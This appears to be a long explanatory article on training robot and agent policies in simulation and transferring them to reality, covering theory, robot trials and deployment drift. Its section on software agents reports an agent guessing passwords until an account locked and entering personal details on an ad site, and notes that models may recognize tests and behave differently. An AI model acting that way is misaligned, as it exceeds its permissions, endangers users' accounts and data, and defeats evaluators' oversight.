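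In the same tests, a policy that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2% of episodes, so estimating them from memory lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization and no estimate reached 62.4%. Kumar and colleagues attribute its lower score to excessive caution, but it also fell sooner on average than the adaptive policy, so any caution it had learned did not make it safer.

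On real hardware, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two components of the estimate changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the gait recovered, since the floor was still slippery. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although training had included loads only up to 6. With the student switched off and a load of more than 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but did not move forward. It walked on sand and mud without a failure, even though the simulated terrain had no soft ground. Perhaps sinking feet need a correction similar to one the policy had learned for another reason. These trials went well beyond the training conditions, although Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover what the robot will meet. With only five trials per task, the indoor results are better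 evidence that such adaptation is possible than of how often it works.

The robot, which had no camera, succeeded in 70% of trials on stairs along a hiking trail. Sudden drops and rocks that blocked several legs at once caused some of the failures. From half a second of history, the policy can detect a slippery floor while the robot is still upright, but it can detect a hole only after a foot has gone in.

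### What a memory should hold

Kumar's student copies a teacher, but there are other ways to train the estimator, the part of the network that reads the history. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. The first trains the estimator to output the true physical values, which are available in simulation. The second trains it to produce whatever summary best helps another network predict the next state. The third has no separate target and adjusts the estimator to improve the policy's return.

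The first test used a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass varied from a tenth of normal to twice normal. A policy with no estimate of these values had an average return of −575, and one that received the true values had −384. With a transformer, a network that can give more weight to the informative moments in the history, all three methods scored between −420 and −382. With a simpler network that weighted all moments equally, they scored between −596 and −511, and when only the mass varied, two of the three did far worse than the policy with no estimate. A policy that acts on a poor estimate can therefore do worse than one that has no estimate.

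In the tests on a real robot arm, each trained policy made 60 attempts to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target, on three surfaces and with four differently filled boxes. Policies without an estimate succeeded in 69% of attempts, and the best adaptive ones in 78%. When the boxes were also weighted off-centre, these rates fell to 32% and 48%. The same adaptive policies had succeeded in 78% of attempts with off-centre boxes in simulation, so memory made up for only part of the reality gap. Training the estimator on the true physical values gave 33% on the real arm with off-centre boxes, almost the same as having no estimate, which fits with Kumar's result that physical values are a poor target for estimation.

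A longer history did not help much either. On the pendulum, estimators that used 10 past moments mostly did slightly better than those that used 30. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that a longer history takes more time to fill, so the policy makes its early decisions on incomplete information.

Large robot models now use much longer records. The model in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) uses its recent observations and actions to adjust to a new robot without changing its weights. Its developers warn that this kind of mechanism can end up just copying recent actions, which fails when those actions were unusual. The policy in *RoboTTT* (2026) has a memory of about five minutes, and some of its abilities appeared only when the memory was long. It is only borderline frozen, because its memory consists of "fast weights" that gradient descent updates while the robot works.

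*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between adaptation stored in the current context, in a record outside the network, and in the network's parameters. Another survey, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), recommends that researchers report how much history a policy uses and when its memory resets. Those details affect what a test can establish. A policy whose memory clears before each task always starts from a condition that engineers can reproduce, but one whose memory lasts for months may reach a condition that no test ever produced, even though its weights haven't changed since it passed.

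### A machine with a reversed motor

The value of memory, and its danger, are easiest to see in a system with one variable. Let $x$ be a machine's distance from where it should be, and $u$ the command to its motor:

$$x' = 1.2x + bu, \qquad b \in \{+1, -1\}$$

Here $x'$ is the distance one step later. With the motor off, this distance grows by 20% per step. The sign $b$ is unknown, as if the motor might be wired backwards.

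A policy without memory might use a fixed gain, $u = -kx$, so that its action is proportional to the error. Each step then multiplies the error by $1.2 - bk$, and the error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ to be between 0.2 and 2.2 when $b=+1$, and between −2.2 and −0.2 when $b=-1$. No value of $k$ satisfies both conditions, so randomizing $b$ during training cannot produce a fixed gain that works in both cases.

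The policy can solve the problem with one experiment. Starting from $x=1$, it sends $u=1$ and observes the new error, which is 2.2 if $b=+1$ and 0.2 if $b=-1$. From then on, the command $u = -1.2x/b$ brings the error to zero in a single step.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, studied controllers whose command is a weighted sum of the present and past states. This kind of memory is enough to handle some unknown signs but not others. In the system $x' = ax + u$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, no fixed gain on the present state works, but the command $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilizes both cases without identifying which one applies. When the unknown sign is the motor's, as in $x' = x + bu$ with $b = \pm 1.1$, they report that no linear controller works, with or without memory.

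The reversed motor is a problem of this second kind, and a short argument shows why a linear controller fails. Write the controller as a ratio of two polynomials, $N(z)/D(z)$, where multiplying by $z$ stands for moving one step forward in time. The error dies out only if every root of

$$p(z) = (z - 1.2)\,D(z) + b\,N(z)$$

lies inside the unit circle, and then $p(z)$ is positive for every real $z \geq 1$. At $z = 1.2$ the first term vanishes and leaves $b\,N(1.2)$, which cannot be positive for both signs of $b$. The probing policy escapes because it is nonlinear. It divides the present error by a quantity that it worked out from earlier errors, and no weighted sum can do that, whereas a recurrent neural network can.

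Training may not find a good policy even when one exists. In one experiment by Fujinami and colleagues, with $a = \pm 2$, training reached a cost of 5.1 using a weighted sum of five states. With a more general form of memory, the optimization was unstable and the cost was 21.8. They also trained controllers for a pendulum of unknown mass and length, gradually lengthening the memory. The cost began to fall substantially only when the controller could use five states.

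Now suppose the motor's sign flips while the machine is running, and the policy keeps its old estimate. Its command then has the wrong sign, so the next error is $1.2x + 1.2x = 2.4x$. An error of 0.01 exceeds 60 after ten steps. Acting on the outdated estimate is much worse than leaving the motor off, which would have let the error grow to only 0.06.

The policy may also have no warning that the motor has flipped. While it holds the error at exactly zero, it sends no commands, so it gets no information about the motor. The flip shows up only when something disturbs the machine. A policy that compares its prediction with the result could then correct itself after one step, since it predicted zero and measured 0.024. With noisy sensors, though, one surprising reading is weak evidence, so a cautious designer would let the policy average over more of them. Averaging over more steps improves the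 estimate while conditions are stable but delays its correction after a change. If the policy goes by the majority of its last ten steps, it needs six steps to change its estimate, and the error grows 191-fold in the meantime. If it goes by the last 50, it needs 26 steps, and the error grows almost eight-billion-fold.

### What theory can guarantee

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on the transfer loss of policies trained only in simulation. They treat the simulator as a set of environments with different dynamics, one of which is the real environment, though nobody knows which. Domain randomization draws each environment with equal probability, and the theory assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set. That policy may use everything it has observed since the episode began.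 The transfer loss $L$ is again the gap to the best policy for the real environment, here measured in total undiscounted reward over an episode of $H$ steps. With a reward of at most 1 per step, the loss can never exceed $H$. The important question is whether it grows in proportion to $H$, so that the policy keeps losing reward at a constant rate, or more slowly, so that the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as $H$ increases.

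| Simulated set | Transfer loss over $H$ steps |
|---|---|
| $M$ environments, every two clearly different somewhere | Grows only with powers of $\log H$ |
| Any $M$ environments | At most of order $D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$ |
| The hardest sets of $M$ environments | At least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, for any policy |
| Infinitely many environments, smooth around the real one | About $\sqrt{H}$, divided by the chance of drawing a nearby environment |
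| Mistakes that cannot be undone | Can be proportional to $H$ |
| A large set that is not smooth around the real environment | Can be proportional to $H$ |

All but the fifth row rely on a number $D$, the diameter. From any state, some policy can reach any other state within $D$ steps on average, so no mistake is final. Chen and colleagues call two environments separated if, for at least one state and action, their probabilities for the next state differ by a total of at least $\delta$. For separated sets, their Theorem 1 gives

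$$L = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. The loss barely depends on the length of the episode, because the policy pays once to identify its environment and then acts almost optimally.

This is hard to prove because nobody knows what the trained policy does, so Chen and colleagues design a simple policy to compare it with. The simple policy visits the states where the candidate environments differ, rules out the environments that do not match its observations, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this simple policy loses at most $C$ in every environment. The trained policy has the best average return over the set, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Losses are never negative, so if the average over $M$ environments is at most $C$, the loss in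 any one of them, including the real one, is at most $MC$.

When some candidates are nearly identical, the designed policy may never find out which one is real. It then acts as if it were in the most rewarding candidate that still fits the evidence. If it earns as much reward as that candidate would give, it loses nothing, and if it earns less, the shortfall is evidence against that candidate. This policy loses about $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying by $M$ gives Theorem 2, the bound in the second row.

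Theorem 3, in the third row, shows that no policy can avoid the square-root loss. Suppose one of $M$ actions gives slightly more reward than the rest, by $\epsilon$ per step. Detecting a difference of $\epsilon$ through random noise takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ trials. If $\epsilon$ is around $1/\sqrt{H}$, the episode ends before the policy can reliably identify that action, and by then it has lost about $\epsilon H = \sqrt{H}$ in reward.

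Most real simulators draw friction and similar properties from continuous ranges, so the set is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real environment is zero. For this case Theorem 4 gives

$$L = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\epsilon} + \lambda\epsilon\right)$$

Here $d$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the set is, $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing an environment within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and $\lambda$ limits how quickly the trained policy's return changes with that distance. Smoothness means that training often draws environments close to the real one and that the policy's return in them is similar to its return in the real one. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges could reduce $\nu_\epsilon$ by a factor of about a thousand and weaken this bound by the same factor.

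These results explain why memory and randomization should be used together. Without memory, the policy cannot tell the environments apart, and its worst-case loss is proportional to $H$. The bounds are loose, so they are informative mainly for long runs, when the theory's assumptions are least likely to hold. With ten environments, $D = 10$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound of Theorem 2 falls below the trivial limit $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at fifty decisions a second.

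### The assumptions in a long deployment

The first assumption is that the real environment belongs to the simulated set. Strictly speaking, this is false for every physical robot, since simulators leave effects out, but Kumar's robot on sand shows that a policy can cope anyway. The reversed motor helps show when it can. Suppose the policy considers only $b=+1$ and $b=-1$, and the real value is 0.5. After the probe, the policy settles on $+1$ and sends $u=-1.2x$, and the error shrinks by 40% at every step. The error shrinks for any real value between 1/6 and 11/6. At $b=2$ the policy still identifies the sign correctly, but every command overshoots, so the error changes sign and grows by 20% at each step. A small departure from the simulated set may therefore do no harm, but the theorems don't establish how large a departure must be to cause harm.

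A policy can also fail when the real environment is in the set but rare. For episodes of $H$ steps, Chen and colleagues describe a set of $M = 4H+5$ environments with two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The second gives at least 1/4 less in every environment except one, where it gives 1. With 100 steps, there are 405 environments. Trying the second action once lowers the episode's total reward by about 0.25 on average, while the chance of discovering the exceptional environment raises it by at most 50/405, or about 0.12. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never tries the second action. If the exceptional environment is the real one, the policy gets 1/2 less than it could at every step, for as long as it runs. Its memory doesn't help, because it never takes the action that would identify the environment. This is the failure in the last row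 of the table.

Irreversible mistakes, such as a robot breaking its leg, cause the failure in the row above. In a simple example, a policy must choose one of $M$ doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the others lead to rooms that give no reward. The policy cannot leave the room it enters, and each simulated environment has the reward behind a different door. The policy can only guess, so with ten doors it loses 90% of the possible reward on average.

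Testing how the environment behaves can itself cause irreversible damage. If the machine with the uncertain motor breaks when its error exceeds 2, the probe $u=1$ destroys it whenever $b=+1$. A smaller probe, $u=0.1$, leads to an error of 1.3 or 1.1, and both are safe. But if the sensor can be wrong by 0.2, the smaller probe no longer reveals the sign, and the error keeps growing while the policy repeats it. Han and Feng propose that a policy should accept little risk while its estimate of the environment is poor, and more as the estimate improves. Their analysis assumes that the real environment stays fixed, so it does not cover a change that comes after the policy has started to accept more risk.

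Chen and colleagues make that assumption too, as their real environment is one member of the set from the first step to the last. What happens if it changes? The following calculation is an illustration and not a theorem. Suppose that changes divide a run of $H$ steps into $K$ equal stretches, that the environment stays within the simulated set throughout, and that the policy notices each change at once and starts identifying afresh. If a stretch of $h$ steps costs $c\sqrt{h}$, the total is

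$$K \cdot c\sqrt{H/K} = c\sqrt{KH}$$

With $c=1$ and a million steps, the loss is 1,000 if nothing changes and 10,000 if changes divide the steps into a hundred stretches. If a change comes every $m$ steps, then $K = H/m$ and the loss is $cH/\sqrt{m}$, which is proportional to $H$. For $m = 100$, the policy loses a tenth of a point per step. This rate never improves, because each change makes part of what the policy has found out useless. A policy that fails to notice the changes would do worse.

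Results proved for a related problem have the same form. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give a method for learning in the changing environment itself, without knowing in advance how often it will change. Over $T$ steps with $L$ changes, the loss is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines a simpler setting with repeated choices among options whose payoffs change abruptly at random times. In this setting, $\sqrt{LT}$ is the best possible rate, and as the frequency of changes approaches a constant, the unavoidable loss approaches linear growth in $T$.

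Loss that grows linearly can still grow slowly, and designers can prepare a policy for changing conditions by simulating the changes in training. Kumar and colleagues resampled friction, load and motor strength during training episodes, every 2.5 seconds on average, and about once a second in simulated tests. The adaptive policy earned an average reward of 5.22, compared with 5.23 for a policy that always knew the true conditions. If changes can be detected as quickly as these and stay close to the simulated ranges, a constant rate of loss may be acceptable.

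### Ranges fitted to real data

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that uses recordings from the real system to decide what to simulate. The engineer picks a family of distributions over the simulator's parameters, such as bell curves, and selects the one that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They prove that, as recordings accumulate, this distribution converges to the true parameters and its width shrinks to zero. In the terms of Theorem 4, training then almost always draws environments close to the real one. They also tighten Theorem 1, so that the loss depends on episode length only through a single factor of $\log(MH)$.

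The proof requires that the real system belongs to the simulated family and that the recordings contain situations in which different parameters would produce different behavior. If a robot has only walked slowly, its data may fit many values of motor strength equally well. The method then narrows the distribution to the parameters that explain slow walking, which may still differ widely. If the real system is outside the family, the method converges to the best available fit, which may not be good enough. The guarantee also applies only to recordings made under a fixed policy, which a system that keeps updating its weights does not produce.

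*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how wide the ranges should be when data are limited, for systems with linear dynamics and a cost that grows with the square of the error and of the command. The method estimates the dynamics from $N$ experiments and randomizes uniformly over a region that contains the true values with high probability. The extra cost, compared with the best controller for the true system, then falls in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as much data reduces it to about a tenth. No method can achieve a faster rate. Treating the estimate as exact does equally well once data are plentiful. Worst-case control over the same region can work with less data, because it can stabilize a system that is known only roughly, but the paper's bound for it is weaker when data are plentiful. Matching the ranges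 to the remaining uncertainty is therefore a sensible choice for a system that does not change.

For a system that does change, fitting the simulation closely to recordings may remove the skill that memory-based adaptation needs. Suppose every recording of the machine comes from a time when its motor was connected correctly. The fitted distribution then contains only $b=+1$, and the best policy for it is the fixed gain $u=-1.2x$. Training on this distribution does not reward the policy for probing or for comparing its predictions with the results. If the sign later flips, the error grows 2.4-fold per step for as long as the policy runs, and a recurrent network trained on the same distribution could fail in the same way. To keep a policy adaptable, engineers have to simulate conditions that they would not expect from their recordings.

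## How well do simulation-trained policies work in the real world?

The theorems don't establish how far reality can differ from the simulator before a policy fails, so the evidence has to come from trials on real machines. All the robot trials described here tested frozen policies.

### Walking and running

Walking robots provide the best evidence that simulation training works. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in front of it. In simulation, the policy succeeded in almost all of the 1,000 trials on each terrain. They also ran 20 trials per terrain on the real robot.

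| Terrain | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Stairs, going up | 20 of 20 |
| Stairs, going down | 20 of 20 |
| Platform, 40 cm high | 20 of 20 |
| Gap, 80 cm wide | 19 of 20 |
| Platform, 45 cm high | 19 of 20 |
| Gap, 90 cm wide | 17 of 20 |

The last two rows lie outside the training range, which went up to 40 cm platforms and 80 cm gaps. Outdoors, the robot also covered 1.3 kilometres of stairs, slopes and rough ground in 40 minutes without a misstep.

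A perfect score over 20 trials can overstate reliability, because a robot that falls on one staircase in ten would still climb 20 in a row 12% of the time. Similar results on other robots make a fluke less likely. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) reports 29 successes in 30 attempts at single obstacles with another make of humanoid, and 13 in 15 at heights outside its training range. The robot also completed four of five courses that combined several obstacles, where one mistake ends the trial.

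Simulation can closely predict real results on simple measures. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for a four-legged robot with wheels for feet in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*. In simulation, the policy for flat ground succeeded at least 90% of the time on steps up to 7 cm high, and the policy for rough ground did so on steps up to 23 cm. The real robot managed a single step of 10 cm with the first policy and 24 cm with the second.

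Simulated scores are less useful for choosing between two good policies. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compares humanoid policies trained with and without a penalty for stepping on edges. Both climbed simulated stairs in 100% of trials. On real stairs, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in all ten trials and the other in eight of ten. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference, but the policy trained with the penalty had also placed more of each foot on the step in simulation, which hinted that it might do better.

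In *LoComposition* (2026), a policy for a four-legged robot mastered harder simulated terrain when training did not penalize energy use, but that advantage did not carry over to the real robot. The policies trained with and without the penalty each crossed flat ground in five out of five trials, but the one trained without it used about twice as much energy. Delay may be part of the reason. Adding 20 milliseconds of delay to the simulation raised the error in the robot's speed from 0.19 to 0.26 with the penalty and from 0.17 to 0.47 without it.

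### Drone racing

A simulator for drone racing can leave out contact because the drone normally touches nothing, but at racing speed small errors lead to crashes. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

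Swift's training also used data from real flights. The team flew the real drone around the track and recorded how its motion and its estimates of its position differed from the simulator's. They then added those errors to the simulator and trained the policy further there, so the corrections were specific to one drone and one track.

Of the ten races that Swift lost, it collided with the opponent in four, hit a gate in four and was slower in two. The policy received no information about the other drone, so it flew just as aggressively when a safe lap would have been enough to win. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. They add that Swift had never learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still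 works.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. The organizers supplied the drones and the track and banned motion capture, the external camera system that Kaufmann's team had used to collect its corrections. The drone had to locate itself with a single camera and motion sensors.

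The team's most reliable policy, which was also one of the slowest, completed 88.4% of 43 real flights. In simulation, each policy succeeded in about 90% of 100 flights, with the drone's physical properties varied by up to 30%. Across all the policies, simulation predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because the simulator did not reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Differences between simulated and real physics caused fewer problems. On the fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went outside the 30% range.

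### Robot arms that work from camera images

Performance often drops much more between simulation and reality for robot arms that rely on colour images. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars et al., 2026) compares two ways of training such an arm. In two-phase distillation, a teacher learns the task from exact object positions, which only the simulator can supply, and a student then learns to copy the teacher's actions from images. In direct training, the policy that sees the images learns from reward, without a teacher. Both methods used the same network design and amount of computing, and the researchers measured success in simulation over 1,024 episodes.

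| Task | Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Direct | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Lift a cube | Two-phase | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | Direct | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | Two-phase | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance | Direct | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
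| Insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance | Two-phase | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |

The two methods never differed by more than six percentage points in simulation, but on the real arm they differed by more than 40 points on both of the harder tasks. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because the team trained each policy three times, tested each version five times on the real arm, and reported the full trials only for the best version.

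The weakness did show up in simulation when Marangola and colleagues tested the policies beyond the training range, with heavier objects, a shifted camera view or pushes to the gripper. The two-phase policies lost about 42% of their success rate, and the direct ones lost 14%. Most of this difference had not shown up in tests on conditions drawn from the training distribution, as with OpenAI's block-turning policies.

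One explanation is that the teacher's actions may depend on information that the student cannot get from images. A teacher that knows where the hole is can move straight to it. A student trained to copy that motion is not rewarded for a slower approach that would keep the hole in view, whereas direct training rewards any approach that works. Kumar's walking robot also had a teacher and a student, but the student only estimated eight numbers, and the walking policy had learned from reward.

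The choice of image network mattered even more than the training method. The direct policies used a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and the team tried several such networks on the peg task. Policies using the best three succeeded 82%, 73% and 73% of the time in simulation, and 67%, 3% and 10% of the time on the real arm, respectively. The simulated scores alone gave no reason to expect two of the three to fail almost completely.

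In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a computer program written by a language model, so these results concern training in simulation generally, not reinforcement learning. One model writes the program and revises it in simulation. A second model reads the program for weaknesses and proposes new scenes likely to make it fail. A revision replaces the old program only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on the earlier ones.

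On a real robot arm, the program refined by the first model alone put a can into a box in 8 of 20 trials. After the second model helped, the program succeeded in all 20. It also succeeded in all 20 trials when someone moved the box during the attempt, and in 14 of 20 when the can was hidden from one of the cameras. The earlier program failed all of these harder trials. In another experiment, the second model proposed related tasks for practice, and the resulting program succeeded in 74 of 80 trials with new combinations of objects and containers. The program without this practice never succeeded, but the comparison is weak because that program had only ever worked on one task.

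Revising these programs on randomly altered scenes lowered their average success in simulated tests by 0.3 percentage points, while revising them on scenes that the second model chose after reading the code raised it by 14.8 points. Randomization had worked far better for the neural networks of Peng and colleagues. This may be because a learning algorithm can gain a little from each of millions of random scenes, whereas these programs went through only eight rounds of revision, so each scene had to expose a real fault.

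Simulated data can also supplement real data instead of replacing it. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 to 50 human demonstrations of each real task with many more simulated ones. Across a robot arm and a humanoid, this improved real-world performance by an average of 38% over training on the real demonstrations alone. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones raised success from 52% to 86%, with the largest gains in conditions that the real demonstrations did not cover. These policies learned by imitation, so the results don't show how well a policy trained on simulated reward would have done.

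Mixing real and simulated demonstrations does not always beat simulation alone. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on a mixture of 100 real and 400 simulated demonstrations per task completed 28 of 60 real-world trials, and one trained on a mixture with 800 simulated demonstrations completed 32. On the one task where the researchers compared the methods, a policy trained only on 800 simulated demonstrations did better than either mixture. They suspect that the simulated images still looked too different from the real ones for the two sets to combine well.

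### Why some tasks transfer better than others

Walking policies may transfer better than peg-insertion policies because walking needs less precise contact. Poor transfer is usually blamed on contact itself, but a walking robot makes contact at every step. Its foot can land a centimetre from the target and still support it, and the policy can correct the error on the next step. A peg with 2 mm of clearance jams if it is slightly off, and may stay jammed.

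Simulators are particularly poor at modeling fine contact. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by replacing detailed shapes with simpler ones and checking for collisions only at separate moments. Real friction also changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Such errors may alter a walking robot's stride without making it fall, but they can make a robot fail to insert a peg into a hole.

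Fast feedback helps a policy correct for the simulator's errors. Bahnam's drone adjusted its motors 500 times a second, Yu's humanoid chose new joint positions 50 times a second, and Marangola's arm acted 20 times a second. These robots differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of speed. The delay experiment in *LoComposition* is better evidence because it changed only the delay.

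How well a policy transfers also depends on its sensors. A walking policy relies heavily on joint angles and body rotation, which are comparatively easy to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth measurements transfer better than colour images, but Yu and colleagues warn that reflections in strong sunlight can distort the measurements from their humanoid's depth camera.

Soft objects should be even harder for rigid-body simulators, because a towel or a cable changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Marangola and colleagues used a rigid cube, peg and block in their trials, so even their lower scores come from objects that simulators represent fairly well. In a cluttered scene, objects also hide one another and leave the gripper less room for error. In Yoo and colleagues' can-and-box task, hiding the can caused more failures than moving the box.

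### Agents that operate software

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks on websites and in other programs, can also train in simulation. Their simulator is a sandbox, a closed copy of the software in which mistakes have no outside effects. In the talk *From RL to IRL* (2026), Mishra, a researcher at Amazon AGI Lab, describes such a system. The agent receives a task, such as filing an expense claim, and acts in the sandbox. A checker then computes the reward, for instance by looking for the finished claim in a database or by having another model grade the result.

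A sandbox can run the same code as the real website, which removes the problem of approximate physics, but it tends to leave out the interruptions of ordinary computer use. Mishra gives two examples from early training runs. In the first, an agent entered the expense amount correctly but then reached a sign-in page because its session had expired. It guessed passwords until the account locked. In the second, the page contained an advertisement with its own "Submit" button. The agent clicked it, arrived at another website and began to enter personal details. The label marking the advertisement as sponsored was part of an image, so it was missing from the description of the page's structure that the agent received along with a screenshot.

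These examples are illustrations, without failure rates. Mishra's proposed remedy closely resembles domain randomization, in that training should include pop-ups, slow pages, shifting layouts, missing labels and expired sessions. Many training systems restart the run when something breaks, so the agent never practises recovering. Mishra's approach passes the error to the agent, which can refresh the page, wait or ask the user for help.

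Mishra recommends that the reward also penalize dangerous steps along the way. If the checker only tests whether the claim was filed, an agent would get full marks even if it also sent the chief executive an unwanted letter of resignation.

Some sandboxes also simulate the user. In a later run of the expense task, the agent stopped at the sign-in page and handed over control. Another model, playing the user, typed the correct password and handed control back, and the agent prepared to submit the claim. Real people may be away from their desks, misunderstand the request or change their minds. An agent that has practised only with users who respond quickly and correctly may cope badly with others, so developers need to compare its success rate with simulated users to its results in trials with real ones.

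Some language models also recognize tests and behave differently in them. An agent might ask for help whenever a session expires in a sandbox full of invented names, but guess passwords when the same thing happens in a real account. More trials in the same sandbox would not reveal this, because every trial would contain the same clues that it is a test.

### What short trials leave out

Most robot trials last seconds or minutes. The humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* walked continuously for four minutes. Yu's humanoid walked for 40 minutes, which is long for the field, but some problems take longer than that to appear.

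Matsuzawa and colleagues found that motors could overheat when they prepared their wheeled-legged robot for a 2.8-kilometre course through a Japanese city. With the manufacturer's controller, a hip motor overheated and the robot shut down after 26 minutes on one run and 36 on another. The team's own policy for rough ground put a similar load on the hips. Standard simulators do not model heat, and a training episode is far shorter than the tens of minutes over which motors warm up.

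The team noticed that the legs gradually spread outwards as the robot rolled, and guessed that lifting the feet regularly would relieve the hips. They changed the simulated terrain, friction and rewards to encourage this. In a test at about 28°C, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60°C with the new policy, compared with 84°C at shutdown with the manufacturer's controller. The robot then completed the city course six times. People intervened twice, once to move a road cone and once to stop the robot for an oncoming vehicle.

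Those six runs took place over three days and total 6 hours and 38 minutes, less than one working shift. They provide no evidence about wear, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the effects simulators usually omit. Liu and David (2026) also question long-term reliability in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, because simulated data often lack the rare events of real operation and artificial noise is a poor substitute for them. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers must measure sustained operation under changing conditions rather than assume it, and counts dependence on human help as part of a robot's performance.

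That help is easy to overlook when the policy is frozen. The camera on Bahnam's drone sat on a flexible mount, and its angle often changed after an impact or a repair. The team would then fly a lap with one of the safer policies, work out the new angle from the recorded images and correct the settings before racing again. A success rate measured with this maintenance is weak evidence of how the drone would fly after a month without it.

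## Why do real conditions drift away from the simulator?

Machines and their surroundings change over time, as the camera mount on Bahnam's drone did, so a simulator can be accurate when a policy finishes training in it and inaccurate a month later. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) identify four sources of such changes and argue that a deployed system that still receives a reward signal should keep learning from it. These changes also make frozen policies out of date, so the four sources matter even to someone who rejects that advice.

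| Source of change | Physical example | Software example | What the simulator gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Pedestrians find that driverless cars always stop, and step out more often | A recommender system changes what its users like | How the environment responds to this policy |
| Outside changes in dynamics | A robot's joints wear | A programming library renames its commands | How the environment responds to any policy |
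| Changing goals | A warehouse starts to prefer quiet robots to fast ones | A shop changes its rules on refunds | The reward |
| Events never met before | Foam from a burst fire hose covers the pavement | A coding assistant opens a project in a language that one company invented for itself | Which situations can occur |

A change of goals is the easiest of these to fix. The simulated physics is still right, so engineers who know about the new goal can change the reward and retrain in the same simulator.

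The categories overlap. Behdin and colleagues list ageing hardware as an outside change, but a policy that makes a robot stamp its feet will wear out a leg sooner. The hip motors of Matsuzawa's wheeled robot overheated partly because of how the controller held the legs.

Simulated training can miss a rare event because the simulator's designers didn't think of it, or because too few episodes were run for it to occur. If something happens in one episode in a million, there is about a 90% chance that it will never occur in 100,000 training episodes. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each complete 100 episodes a day will encounter it about once a day.

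### A ride-hailing company that changes its own market

The effect of an agent's own actions is clearest at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's introduction of a matching system that learns while it operates. Every few seconds, the system lists the waiting riders and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the set of pairs with the largest total weight.

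Sending the nearest driver is short-sighted, because each trip also decides where that driver will next be free. Lyft therefore estimates $V(s)$, the money that a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. The weight of a match is

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the probability of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $s'$ the driver's situation at the destination. After each match, the system adjusts its estimate by a small step $\alpha$:

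$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Drivers who sit idle earn nothing, so the estimate for their location gradually falls. The estimates come from a weighted sum of factors such as map square, time of day and vehicle type. The team decided against a neural network because it would have been too opaque for such a critical system.

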